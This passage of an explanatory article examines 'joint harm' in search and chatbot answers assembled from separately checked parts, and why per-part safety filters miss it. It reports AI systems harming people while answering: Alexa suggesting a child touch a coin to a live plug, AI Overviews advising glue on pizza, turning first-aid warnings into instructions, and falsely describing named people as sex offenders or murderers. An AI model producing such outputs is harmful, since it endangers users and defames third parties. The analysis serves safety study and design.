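# Safety failures in answers assembled from separately retrieved parts

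## How a composite answer is built and what counts as joint harm

Search engines, chatbots and shopping assistants often answer a question by combining material from separate pieces of software. One finds the text, another picks a picture, others attach links and adverts, and the user sees the result as a unit. Such a reply is a *composite answer*, and each text passage, picture, link, phone number, product, advert or other item in it is a *part*. The most familiar example is Google's AI Overview, a machine-written summary at the top of the results page. Google put its audience at more than 2 billion people in July 2025, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

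The safety filters that Google and OpenAI describe publicly mostly check one item at a time, such as a query, web page, picture or advert. A filter that works this way is a *part-level check*. But a true passage and an innocent picture can mislead, defame or endanger someone when they appear together. *Joint harm* is harm that the assembled answer causes but none of its parts would cause alone.

### From question to screen

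Google's current guide for website owners gives the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Google has published enough about its system for readers to trace most of the steps it takes to answer that question.

The first component takes in the typed words, plus the earlier turns if the user is in a conversation. It must infer what the person wants and predict whether a written answer would help more than a list of links. The safety filter at this stage works by topic. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a policy of withholding overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous subjects. AI Mode, the company's conversational search, aims to fall back on links when a query suggests self-harm. A question about a lawn doesn't trigger the filter, and if it begins with "how", it is very likely to get a written answer. Xu and colleagues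 sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of them, and for 84.3% of those beginning with "how". Health queries got one 26.6% of the time, so the topic filter is far from a ban on sensitive fields.

A model then splits the question into several related searches and runs them at once, which Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, Google's examples are searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove the weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. This step can already cause problems, because the herbicide and no-chemicals searches will return pages written for quite different gardens, even though each page may be excellent for its own search.

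For each search, the retrieval component ranks pages by relevance and quality. Spam filters also run at this stage, as does SafeSearch, which screens out explicit or shocking material. As far as Google describes them, these filters judge each page or item separately. A language model then receives the question and the fetched text and writes an answer from that text, so it does not have to rely on what it learned in training. This method is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The median overview in Xu and colleagues' sample cited eight references, and 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Part of the reason may be that fetching and writing overlap. In *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of its guidance, Google says its models look for more supporting pages while they generate the response.

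Only part of what the writing model optimises is public. Google says it trained AI Mode with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs, to favour statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the inputs. As Google describes it, the reward applies to statements. Google also says that its general content policies for Search cover overviews and AI Mode. Parents would have trouble finding that out. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, an assessment that used children's test accounts between May and July 2026, notes that neither Google's family safety guidance nor its search content policy repository mentions either feature.

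Adding source links to an answer requires a separate matching step. One of Google's patent applications describes a way to do this, though the live product may work differently. In Patsnap's summary of the application, a reply to "Is it good to drink coffee" has three linked portions, and the system shows source documents that verify them. A component built like this checks whether a document supports a portion of the text, but not whether the portions give sound advice when read together.

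The picture component depends heavily on words. Google's advice on images is that the text and metadata of the page around a picture can greatly influence how and where it appears in search results. So a photograph of a wildflower on a page about lawn weeds has a fair chance of turning up in a search for lawn weeds. SafeSearch would let it through, since a wildflower is not explicit. The text and picture can also come from different sources. In 2017 a search for "how to tie a shoe" produced a box with text from Kidspot and an image from Prezi, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Webmasters Upset Over Google Featured Snippet Sourcing Different Images* (2017). The same trade site had first spotted the practice in a box of baby boys' names. Both cases are old and were harmless, but they show how the parts are combined.

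According to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, adverts above or below an overview go through the ordinary auction, while adverts inside one must also match the overview's content. In Google's example, a person with a green swimming pool reads advice on cleaning it and sees adverts for pool vacuum cleaners. The lawn question would presumably attract adverts for weedkiller. Google again filters by topic, showing no adverts inside overviews on alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare, politics and some other subjects. Xu and colleagues found no adverts inside any of their 7,583 overviews, but this probably reflects their sample, because sport and entertainment dominated the queries.

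OpenAI began testing adverts below ChatGPT's replies in February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that a system separate from the chat model picks the adverts. This system takes in the conversation, the advertiser's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about suitable topics, and it weighs relevance and bids. OpenAI keeps adverts away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. The advert can depend on the conversation, but by default the chat model has no access to the advert, so its answer doesn't take the advert into account. OpenAI's introduction for advertisers describes a brand safety check on the pairing, which is meant to keep brands away from unpleasant conversations by showing adverts only near chats that are safe and appropriate. Neither article describes a check for whether the advert changes the meaning of the advice above it.

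### Side by side, cut out, or rewritten

After retrieving the parts, a system can place them side by side or have a language model turn them into new text. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, treat these options as a scale from quoting sources to rewriting them, and point out that a search engine leaves synthesis to the user.

A traditional results page is at the quoting end, because its boxes come from independent components and the reader combines them. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined the results of 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. An overview and a featured snippet appeared together for 22% of the queries, and annotators found the two inconsistent in 33% of those cases. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets included medical safeguards. The inconsistency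 rate suggests that nothing reliably reconciles the boxes before the user sees them. It does not measure joint harm, because when two boxes disagree, one of them may simply be wrong.

A featured snippet is an extract from one page, shown in its own box. Google's *Featured snippets and your website* explains that it reverses the usual order of a search result by putting the text before the link. Google's policies for snippets prohibit, among other things, dangerous content and claims that contradict expert consensus on medicine or science, but they apply only to what appears in the box. An extract can comply with all of them and still fail the person who asked. In 2018, Google gave the example of people who searched for how the Romans told time at night and got a snippet about sundials. The system had chosen a passage that answered a similar question, how the Romans told time in general. The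 source page went on to explain that they used water clocks at night, but the extract left that out. Google also admitted that "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" returned contradictory snippets, because its systems sometimes favoured pages that agreed with the wording of the question.

An AI Overview is new text that a model writes from several pages. On a results page, readers can at least tell that two boxes came from two places. In an overview, a single sentence can combine material from two sites, and the links are the only sign of this. Google concedes that AI Mode may "misinterpret web content or miss context". Counting parts is a little awkward because the overview also appears among other boxes on the results page. Its text counts as one part when a picture appears beside it, and as an assembly of parts when its own sentences draw on different sites.

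### A definition, and four failures outside it

Let $q$ be the question, $p_1, \dots, p_n$ the parts as they appear in the answer, and $A$ the whole answer in its final layout. Let $h$ equal 1 when an ordinary reader who takes the material at face value would come away seriously misled, in danger, or believing something false and damaging about a person, and 0 otherwise. The answer carries joint harm when

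$$h(q, A) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad h(p_i) = 0 \ \text{for every } i.$$

The question appears on one side only because a part-level check covers one part alone, whereas the user reads the whole answer with their question in mind. A passage about Roman sundials can be fine on its own but wrong as an answer to a question about telling time at night. $A$ includes layout because position affects meaning. For example, a picture directly above a name looks like a picture of the thing named. Careful reviewers will sometimes disagree about a case because the phrase "ordinary reader" is open to interpretation.

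Researchers who study models that take both pictures and text describe a similar problem, the *safe-safe-unsafe case*, in which reviewers rate a picture and a text safe separately but unsafe together. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as $S_tS_i \to U$, for safe text and safe image leading to an unsafe output. *COMIC* (2026) describes harm in hateful memes as often arising from the interaction of layout, embedded text and context. The safe-safe-unsafe tests concern what a user sends to a model, so their scores do not carry over directly to composite answers, which a model sends to a user.

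Some well-known failures fall outside the definition because one part was already harmful on its own. In May 2024 AI Overviews told people to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza. Google's account of the episode, *AI Overviews*, traces the rock advice to a satirical article that a geological software provider had republished, and gives the glue advice as an example of sarcastic or trolling forum content. A check could have rejected the glue advice without examining any other part of the answer.

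A statement that the model invented is also a fault in one part, because it is false even on its own. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the cited pages. They found that 7.0% of the claims appeared nowhere in the cited text and that a cited page contradicted another 2.7%. Some of the 7.0% will not be inventions, because the crawler skipped social media and video sites and reached some weather pages after the forecast had changed. Joint harm could still occur in the 41.9% of overviews where every claim matched a cited source. Xu and colleagues did not test whether those claims misled anyone when read together, and checking claims one by one could not have shown this.

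Harm from a planted source is not joint harm. A fraudster may publish their own phone number as a bank's helpline and wait for a search system to pick it up. Google treats pages that people mass-produce to manipulate its AI responses as spam. A filter may well miss the number, since one phone number looks much like another, but the false listing would do the same damage alone. The definition depends on where the harm lies, however hard it is to detect. A user who deliberately splits a forbidden request into harmless pieces intends the harm and puts the pieces together themselves, so that case is misuse.

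The remaining cases are either strict or looser. In the strict case, every part is accurate and unaltered, and the harm comes entirely from the combination. In the looser case, a part was acceptable on its source page but lost context when the system extracted it. The sundial snippet is a harmless example. Some looser cases strain the definition, because a passage that has lost a warning may mislead even by itself. They still belong to the subject because the source page is sound and readers can't tell from the extract what is missing. The lost context can also be about the source itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, describe answers that cite a passage supporting the claim but omit a relationship that changes how the passage should be read, such as a manufacturer's ownership of the site that reviews its product. When evidence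 is missing, their proposed audit leaves the case unresolved rather than assuming that the source is independent. They have tested the rules on synthetic records so far, and those tests don't measure how often real answers have the problem.

### The wrong mushroom

In a constructed example, someone asks a search assistant whether field mushrooms are good to eat. The retrieval component finds an accurate passage, which says that the field mushroom, *Agaricus campestris*, is edible, grows in grassland, and has a white cap and pink gills that darken to brown. The picture component finds a stock photograph in a nature magazine article about dangerous lookalikes. The photograph shows a white mushroom correctly labelled "*Amanita virosa*", the destroying angel, which can kill. It matches the query very well because the article, written to warn people who pick field mushrooms, repeats the words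 "field mushroom" many times. The assistant puts the photograph above the passage but omits the label because the layout has no space for it.

Every filter can work as intended. The passage is true, the photograph is genuine, SafeSearch would not block a picture of a mushroom, and both links lead to respectable sites. An advert system that matches adverts to the answer might add one for a foraging basket. The passage alone gives $h = 0$, and so does the photograph, because without words it doesn't identify the mushroom or indicate whether it is edible. Together, in answer to that question, they give $h = 1$, because the reader has learned to recognise a deadly mushroom as an edible one. The mention of pink gills might save a careful reader, but a photograph taken from above would not show the gills. The four other failures don't apply, because no part was harmful alone, the model invented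 nothing, nobody planted anything, and the user asked in good faith.

Whether this is the strict case depends on whether the label counts as part of the photograph. The image is unaltered but has lost its label, which puts the example on the looser side. The example would be strict if the layout kept the label, with "*Amanita virosa*" in small grey type under the picture. Every part would then be accurate and complete, but a reader who does not know the Latin names would be in as much danger as before.

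## Why checking each part cannot settle the whole

In the mushroom example, the passage and the photograph each pass their check, but the answer could kill someone. If the photograph showed a real field mushroom instead, both parts would still pass and the answer would be safe. A system that has only the part verdicts can't tell these two answers apart, so it will get one of them wrong whether it allows or blocks them.

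In symbols, let $v(A) = (h(p_1), \dots, h(p_n))$ be the list of part verdicts for an answer $A$, and let $R$ be any rule that turns such a list into a decision to show or block the answer. For two answers $A$ and $B$ to the question $q$,

$$v(A) = v(B) \ \Rightarrow \ R(v(A)) = R(v(B)).$$

If $h(q, A) = 1$ and $h(q, B) = 0$, the shared decision is wrong for either $A$ or $B$. This holds whether $R$ is a vote, a weighted sum or a large neural network. More accurate part-level checks don't prevent the error, because it occurs even when every part verdict is correct.

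Blocking some of these answers at random does no better. Suppose $R$ randomly blocks a fraction $r$ of the answers whose parts all pass. By definition, all joint harms are among those answers, so $R$ catches a fraction $r$ of the joint harms. This is its *recall*. It also blocks a fraction $r$ of the harmless answers whose parts all pass, which is its *false alarm rate* on those answers. To catch nine in ten joint harms, it would have to block nine in ten of those harmless answers too.

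Being stricter about parts, for example by keeping photographs of the destroying angel out of the system altogether, does not solve the problem in general. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no list of approved parts can work in general for AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and send messages. In their construction, a sender of type $k$ transmits the number $k$, and a receiver of type $k$ runs a dangerous program only if it gets that number. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. The list then also approves sender 1 with receiver 1, which are dangerous together.

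The proof depends only on which pairs are safe, so it also applies to answers about mushrooms. One good answer puts a photograph of the destroying angel beside a passage saying that the destroying angel is deadly, and another puts a photograph of the field mushroom beside a passage saying that field mushrooms are edible. A list of approved parts that allows both answers must include all four parts, so it also allows the photograph of the destroying angel beside the passage saying that field mushrooms are edible. Removing that photograph would prevent this, but the system could no longer show anyone what a destroying angel looks like. The general idea is older than AI agents. Franco and Gershenson credit McCullough with showing that two secure computer systems can form an insecure one when connected.

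### The same caption with another picture

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook AI built a dataset full of such pairs for *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), to test whether models could understand a picture and its caption together. They started from more than a million images in public social media groups in the United States. Trained annotators rebuilt suitable memes with stock photographs and rated them for hatefulness. For each hateful meme, they then looked for the smallest change of picture or caption that would make it harmless.

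The paper explains the method with mild invented memes, since real ones would be distasteful. "Love the way you smell today" is an insult over a picture of a skunk and a compliment over a picture of roses. The skunk picture is also harmless with the caption "skunks have a very particular smell". Kiela and colleagues call a meme "multimodal hate" if annotators found both a replacement picture and a replacement caption that would each make it harmless. VLSU, a later benchmark, includes the same pattern in its safe-safe-unsafe cases.

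The annotators did not rate the captions and pictures separately, so the claim that the parts are harmless is an inference. If a caption appears in a meme that nobody finds hateful, the caption presumably isn't hateful by itself. This is reasonable but not certain, because a new picture could in principle make a hateful caption read as harmless.

The make-up of the test set gives a rough estimate of how well a system could do by judging each part separately. Multimodal hate, which comes from the caption and picture together, makes up 40% of the set. Another 10% are memes with a caption or picture that is hateful by itself, and the remaining 50% are harmless. A rule that judged every caption and picture perfectly would catch the 10% and could do no better than let everything else through. It would be right 60% of the time but catch only one in five hateful memes.

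Kiela and colleagues tried something close to this. They averaged the score of a model that saw only the caption with the score of one that saw only the picture, and got 63.2% accuracy. The caption model alone got 62.8%, so adding the picture score gained only 0.4 points, as expected from the argument. Both results slightly exceed 60%, probably because some captions hint at the pictures that usually go with them. The best model that took in both together reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. These models are now very old, so their scores don't show what current ones can do.

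*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) describes the system that came third in the 3,173-participant competition built on this dataset. The system's designers stress that the altered memes force a model to reason about picture and text together.

### Adding and removing parts

Adding a part to an answer can make it safer or more dangerous. The passage about field mushrooms is safe alone. Adding the unlabelled photograph makes the answer dangerous. Adding a prominent caption, "Deadly lookalike: do not eat", then makes it safe again, and probably more useful than the passage alone, because the photograph is now part of a warning.

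Removing a part can also make an answer unsafe. Suppose an answer recommends paracetamol for a fever, shows a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol, and warns the reader not to take both. If a space limit cuts the warning, the advice is still sound and the product is still ordinary, but some readers will take a double dose. The same can happen when a filter deletes a doubtful part, so the shortened answer needs its own check.

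This limits how far the mathematics of AI agents applies to the answer problem. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) models agents as sets of capabilities, with rules such as "$u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$". If $f$ is forbidden, an agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ is safe, but the two together are not. Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation is not new and cites decades of work on logic and computer security. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

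In Spera's model, agents gain capabilities and never lose them, so nothing can make an unsafe set safe, and any subset of a safe set is also safe. A system can therefore work out the smallest dangerous combinations once, store them, and block anything that contains one. For composite answers, this method would block some safe answers and approve some unsafe ones. It would block the photograph with the "do not eat" caption, because the dangerous pair is still present, and approve the paracetamol answer without its warning, because the full answer was safe.

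### Fifteen pairs and ten thousand answers

A designer could also check pairs of parts, and the $6 \times 5 / 2 = 15$ pairs in a six-part answer are manageable, but some harms depend on three parts. In the paracetamol case, the advice, the product and the missing warning all matter, so checking the advice or the product alone would not catch the problem. Six parts make 20 triples, and 57 combinations of two or more parts in all. Eight parts make 28 pairs and 247 such combinations.

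These numbers are for one finished answer. Vetting answers in advance is much harder, because the system must consider every part it might have chosen. With four slots and ten candidates for each, there are 40 parts to check but $10^4 = 10{,}000$ possible answers. If the layout can put the four parts in any order, there are 240,000. With eight slots, even in a fixed order, there are 100 million. These counts are for a single question, and whether the same parts are safe together can depend on the question. A company could perhaps vet stored answers to its most common questions, but not every answer it might show.

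The user sees only one of the 10,000 combinations, so a single whole-answer check is enough to cover the question and the assembled answer as the user will see them. This check has to cover more text than a part-level check and can't start until the answer exists. The number of combinations is therefore a reason against approving them ahead of time, but it doesn't prevent a whole-answer check.

A composite answer is easier to check as a whole than a group of agents, because it has stopped changing by the time it is checked. Franco and Gershenson point out that a group of agents can be treated as one bigger agent, but in the worst case a check must then follow that agent's behaviour through an enormous number of steps. A check on a composite answer can still produce the wrong result.

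### When part-level checks are enough

Checking each part is enough when any harm in the answer is contained in a single part. In that case, $h(q, A)$ is the largest of the $h(p_i)$, and the rule "block if any part fails" is correct. The advice to put glue on pizza was such a case, as were the one in five hateful memes in the test set whose caption or picture was hateful on its own. Filters that check each part take little compute and are worth keeping, though they will sometimes raise a false alarm over an article that quotes the glue advice to mock it.

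Checking each part can also be enough when each part comes with a guarantee that still holds when the parts are combined. Privacy research offers an example of why the guarantee must cover combination. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes a hypothetical employer who can ask a health insurer how many employees have a certain condition. The answer was 416 yesterday and is 417 today, after one new person joined. Each number seems harmless, but together they reveal that the new employee has the condition.

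*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, so that the employer might see 420 and then 415. Formally, a method $M$ for publishing statistics is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's data, and any output $y$,

$$\frac{P[M(x) = y]}{P[M(x') = y]} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that no single person's data can make much difference to what the public sees. Steinke (2022), in *Composition Basics*, gives the short proof that such guarantees add up. If $k$ methods run independently, the probability of seeing all their outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the ratio for the whole is at most

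$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \times \dots \times e^{\varepsilon_k} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_k}.$$

Ten releases that are each 0.1-differentially private are together 1-differentially private, so nobody has to examine the ten outputs side by side. The method is well enough established that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

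This is consistent with the impossibility argument because $\varepsilon$ is a quantity to add up across releases, rather than a pass-or-fail result. If an organisation approved every release with $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less and discarded the values, it would lose track of the total. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) reports that practical systems which started with such "safe" values have ended up with totals in two or even three digits. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the bound on the ratio is about 22,000, so the theorem still holds but its guarantee is too weak to be useful.

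Other privacy guarantees don't combine at all. Under *k-anonymity*, each person in a published table looks the same as at least $k - 1$ others on traits that could identify them. Two tables that each meet this standard can still expose someone when a reader compares them, according to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024). Experiments in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) found that k-anonymity and several of its variants were vulnerable to this.

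Steinke and Ullman also give an example that resembles ordinary content filtering. It involves a secret list of yes-or-no answers, one per person. One program asks the user to guess the list and prints the real one if the guess is close enough. This is safe in practice for a long random list, because almost nobody could guess that well. A second program publishes a very noisy copy of the list, which is also acceptable. But the noisy copy is close enough to count as a good guess, so a user who enters it into the first program almost certainly gets the whole list. The first program was safe only if users had no help. Similarly, a safety rating for a photograph depends on the photograph appearing in normal surroundings.

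An equivalent of differential privacy's $\varepsilon$ for misleading answers would have to limit how much each part could change what the reader believes or does, whatever appeared next to it. Differential privacy enforces its limit by adding noise to each release, and the statistics remain useful because they describe large groups. But a picture of a mushroom is useful because it changes what the reader believes about one particular mushroom, so blurring it enough that it couldn't mislead anyone would also make it unhelpful.

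### Secrets and valves

The US government faces the same problem in handling secrets. Officials must mark which portions of a classified document are classified, and at what level. Yet section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009) also allows them to classify a compilation of items that are each unclassified. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. These two conditions are close to the definition of joint harm, except that the harm is to national security rather than to the reader.

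An earlier order, 13292, had the same wording. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Chief of Naval Operations had told Navy classifiers to pay more attention to such compilations, so the rule was evidently more than a formality. Still, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter from a work on security classification, concedes that it might seem obvious that unclassified items should stay unclassified when combined.

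Some specialists would rather fix the labels. In their view, if a compilation reveals a secret, one of the items must have contained it, and officials should have classified that item. This works when one item does contain the secret, but it doesn't work well for the insurer's two counts, 416 and 417. Withholding either count would protect the new employee, but an official couldn't tell from either number alone whether it is sensitive or should be withheld. The official would have to know the other number, which means looking at the compilation.

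Engineers have a broader version of the argument. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, distinguishes reliability from safety. An engineer can test a valve alone to find out how reliably it meets its specification, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. In one of the book's examples, a chemical reactor is safe only if its catalyst valve and water valve are in the right positions relative to each other. Leveson also points out that a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, though firing it is more dangerous in the mall.

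*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common accuracy score for classifiers, applies this view to AI. It argues that claims that a component performs safely mean little without a context of use, and it counts the social and economic setting as part of the system.

Leveson's book goes further than the impossibility argument above, which shows only that verdicts on the parts are not enough. The book calls statements about the safety of a valve meaningless without information about its context. For composite answers, the weaker claim seems right, because advice to eat rocks is bad in nearly every answer that could contain it. The difference is small in practice, since Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, says that systems theory should add to the study of components, not replace it, and recommends controlling both the components and their interactions. A search company could follow this recommendation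 with a rule that a picture beside advice on an edible species must show that species.

### What richer labels would need

A rule like that needs to know what the picture shows, and a pass-or-fail label such as "safe" doesn't include that information. In principle, more detailed labels could let a system judge the whole from its parts, because a label that was a full copy of its part would lose nothing. The question is how much shorter than a full copy a label could be and still work.

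The label on a mushroom photograph can be short, but it has to identify the species. Suppose there are $k$ species that a reader must not confuse, each with one passage and one photograph. If two photographs had the same label, a rule based on labels would treat them the same beside the first species' passage, even though one would be right and the other wrong. So each photograph needs its own label, which requires at least $k$ labels. For 1,000 species, that is only ten bits per photograph. These labels describe the picture but don't indicate whether it is safe.

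Other parts would need more detailed labels. A passage's label would have to include whom or what the passage is about, the conditions under which it holds, and the warnings it depends on. An advert's label would have to include the product's ingredients and the people who shouldn't use it. The rule for combining the labels would also have to account for the question and the layout, since either can change the verdict.

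Labelling each part and checking the labels for dangerous combinations can work where the dangers are well known. A shop that sells medicines can label each product with its active ingredients and look up every pair in a table of interactions. If the advice were also labelled with the drug it recommends, the shop would catch the second dose of paracetamol without reading the advice.

Labelling parts in advance is much harder when each part could be combined with anything. The photograph of the skunk needs a label for smell only because somebody might write a caption about smell. Kiela and colleagues' other example puts "look how many people love you" over a tumbleweed, and there the label would have to mention that nobody is around. Whoever writes the labels has to guess what every future caption might refer to, which is unnecessary if the check runs after assembly, when the caption is known.

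## Text passages that lose their qualifiers or merge two identities

A detailed label for a text passage would record whom the passage is about and under what conditions its advice holds. Search engines and assistants can lose both kinds of information when they assemble an answer. They may separate a passage from the heading or date that made it safe, or combine true statements about two people who share a name. The resulting text can mislead even without a picture or an advert.

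### How a warning becomes advice

A Google search for "How to make the best risotto" once produced a snippet with a numbered list. Nozzle, a search-marketing company, followed the link to a *Bon Appétit* article and found that the list was of common mistakes, so anyone who cooked from the snippet would have made them.

The fault probably arose in three steps. First, the system matched the query to the article, which was reasonable because the article is about making better risotto. Second, it chose the article's numbered list as the extract. According to Nozzle, Google tends to show numbered lists when a query seems to ask for steps. Third, it copied the items without the subtitle above the list and the line through each item, which told readers to avoid them. The subtitle was outside the extract, and the lines were formatting, which is usually lost when software converts a page to plain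 text.

In 2021 the same fault reportedly affected first aid, when a Google snippet about seizures presented a list of things not to do as advice. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the CDC, the main US public health agency, tells helpers not to hold the person down. If a system drops the "don't" from advice like this, a relative would read an instruction to hold the person down. *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, which examined Google's answers to ten first-aid queries in December 2022 and January 2023, explains that in a disaster or a place with few emergency services, a bystander may have only online instructions until professional help arrives.

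The CDC page is fairly resistant to this fault. Its warning about holding the person down appears under the heading "What to avoid", but the line itself also begins with "Don't", so a system that copied only that line would still include the prohibition.

The seizure snippet only loosely counts as joint harm, because the extract was dangerous by itself, although the source page was sound. A part-level check with some medical knowledge could have caught it. A check that only looked for the snippet's words on the source page would probably have passed it, because the words were there.

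The case of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is less clear. According to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*, the girl had been doing exercises from a physical education teacher's YouTube videos and wanted another challenge. Alexa suggested one it had "found on the web", which was to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, later wrote that her daughter was too smart to try it. Amazon said it fixed the error as soon as it found out and updated Alexa to prevent such suggestions.

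The BBC report doesn't identify the web page. The stunt had circulated on TikTok and other sites for about a year, and fire officials in Britain and the United States had spoken out against it, so many pages that described it were probably warnings. If Alexa took its sentence from one of those, it turned a warning into a suggestion. If the page was promoting the stunt, the source was already harmful and the case falls outside the definition of joint harm. Either way, the system apparently matched the word "challenge" without accounting for what kind of challenge a child doing exercises would want.

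Mistakes are also harder to notice when an answer is spoken. A snippet on a screen appears beside a page title and a link that a suspicious reader can click, but a listener hears only the extract. Google says its snippets are helpful for people who talk to their devices, so the problem is not limited to Alexa.

### Dates, ages and other conditions

Many systems that use retrieval-augmented generation split pages into short passages before anyone asks a question. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) used a copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word passages for its experiments on biographies. At that length, many passages lose their heading. If a medical page had 300 words of advice under the heading "Adults", with the dose at the end, the passage containing the dose would not mention adults but would still closely match a parent's question about the medicine. Developers can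 reduce the problem by attaching headings to passages, but a qualifier can also appear in a footnote, a table column or the page's date.

Xu and colleagues found an example of a lost date in their sample of AI Overviews. One overview said that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., but a cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. Their checking system labelled the claim "vague", meaning that the sources supported it in broader or less specific terms, and counted it as consistent with the sources. This error is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same mistake about a medicine recall could.

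Google lets website owners keep marked text out of snippets or block snippets for a whole page. A hospital, for instance, could mark its list of things not to do during a seizure. But someone there would have to foresee the misreading, and blocking the whole page would also remove the ordinary description under its link in the search results.

### Two people under one name

Names are poor identifiers because people share them. A system could require a second match, such as a birth date or profession, before it joins two passages. But a short passage may not include such details, so the system must leave out useful material or guess.

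Chiang and Lee tested how a language model handles retrieved passages about different people who share a name. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles on people with the same name. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a retrieval program searched for "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name and kept the five best passages. A passage about any of the people with that name matches the search well, so the five passages covered about 2.2 people on average.

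The language model then received these passages with an instruction to write an accurate biography of "the person", citing its sources. This wording implies that there is only one person. But the instruction also included a warning that some of the search results might be irrelevant, and each passage came with the title of its Wikipedia article, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". So the model often had the information it needed to tell the people apart.

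Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but the man who died in 1970 was a different Dick Hanley, from American football. Both dates are correct and appear on Wikipedia, but a reader would conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties. Being well known offers little protection against this kind of confusion. When a model wrote about only one of several people with the same name, it picked the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in just 45% to 55% of cases.

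People with the same name are harder to tell apart on the open web than on Wikipedia because most web pages don't have a title that distinguishes between them. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student who has no Wikipedia article. A system would have to work out whether a LinkedIn profile and several pages of research papers belong to the same student, perhaps by finding a personal homepage that links to both.

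Confusing two people with similar names can be very damaging if one of them has a criminal record. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the plaintiff alleged that Bing had merged him with a convicted man of almost the same name. False associations can also harm businesses. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert planned for December 2025 at Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia after an AI Overview falsely described him as a sex offender. In court papers summarised by Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), he says community members had complained after seeing overviews suggesting that a court had sentenced him for sexual assault and internet luring and placed him on a sex offender registry for 20 years.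 The First Nation later apologised to him publicly, according to Particle.news' *Ashley MacIsaac Sues Google Over AI Summary*.

MacIsaac sued Google for C$1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026. He argued that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the false claims (Irish Examiner, *Canadian fiddler sues Google*). He ended the case by filing a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

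The word "mixup" in Unpublished's headline suggests that Google's system attached another person's convictions to MacIsaac. This is plausible, but the suit ended before a court could establish where the convictions came from. If they came from accurate pages about someone else, the case is joint harm. If the model invented them, the overview contained an ordinary false statement. The damage to MacIsaac was the same either way, but the two faults need different remedies. Better sources would not prevent joint harm, because the sources were already accurate.

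James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over statements that may have merged him with a man of a different name. According to his complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Google said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence without parole and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such statement. Google later allegedly added that the sentence was for murdering three women. Apple TV's *Black Bird* dramatises Keene's attempt to get a suspected serial killer to confess in prison, so pages about Keene often describe another man's crimes. A system could have attached those crimes to Keene because both men appear in the same passages. That explanation is a guess, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true. If the guess is right, matching full names more strictly would not have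 been enough to prevent the error.

### Scoring facts one at a time

At the time of Chiang and Lee's study, a common way to score a machine-written biography was *FActScore*. It breaks the text into short statements called atomic facts, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. For a paragraph $y$ with a list of facts $F$ and a source $C$,

$$\text{FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{a \in F} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

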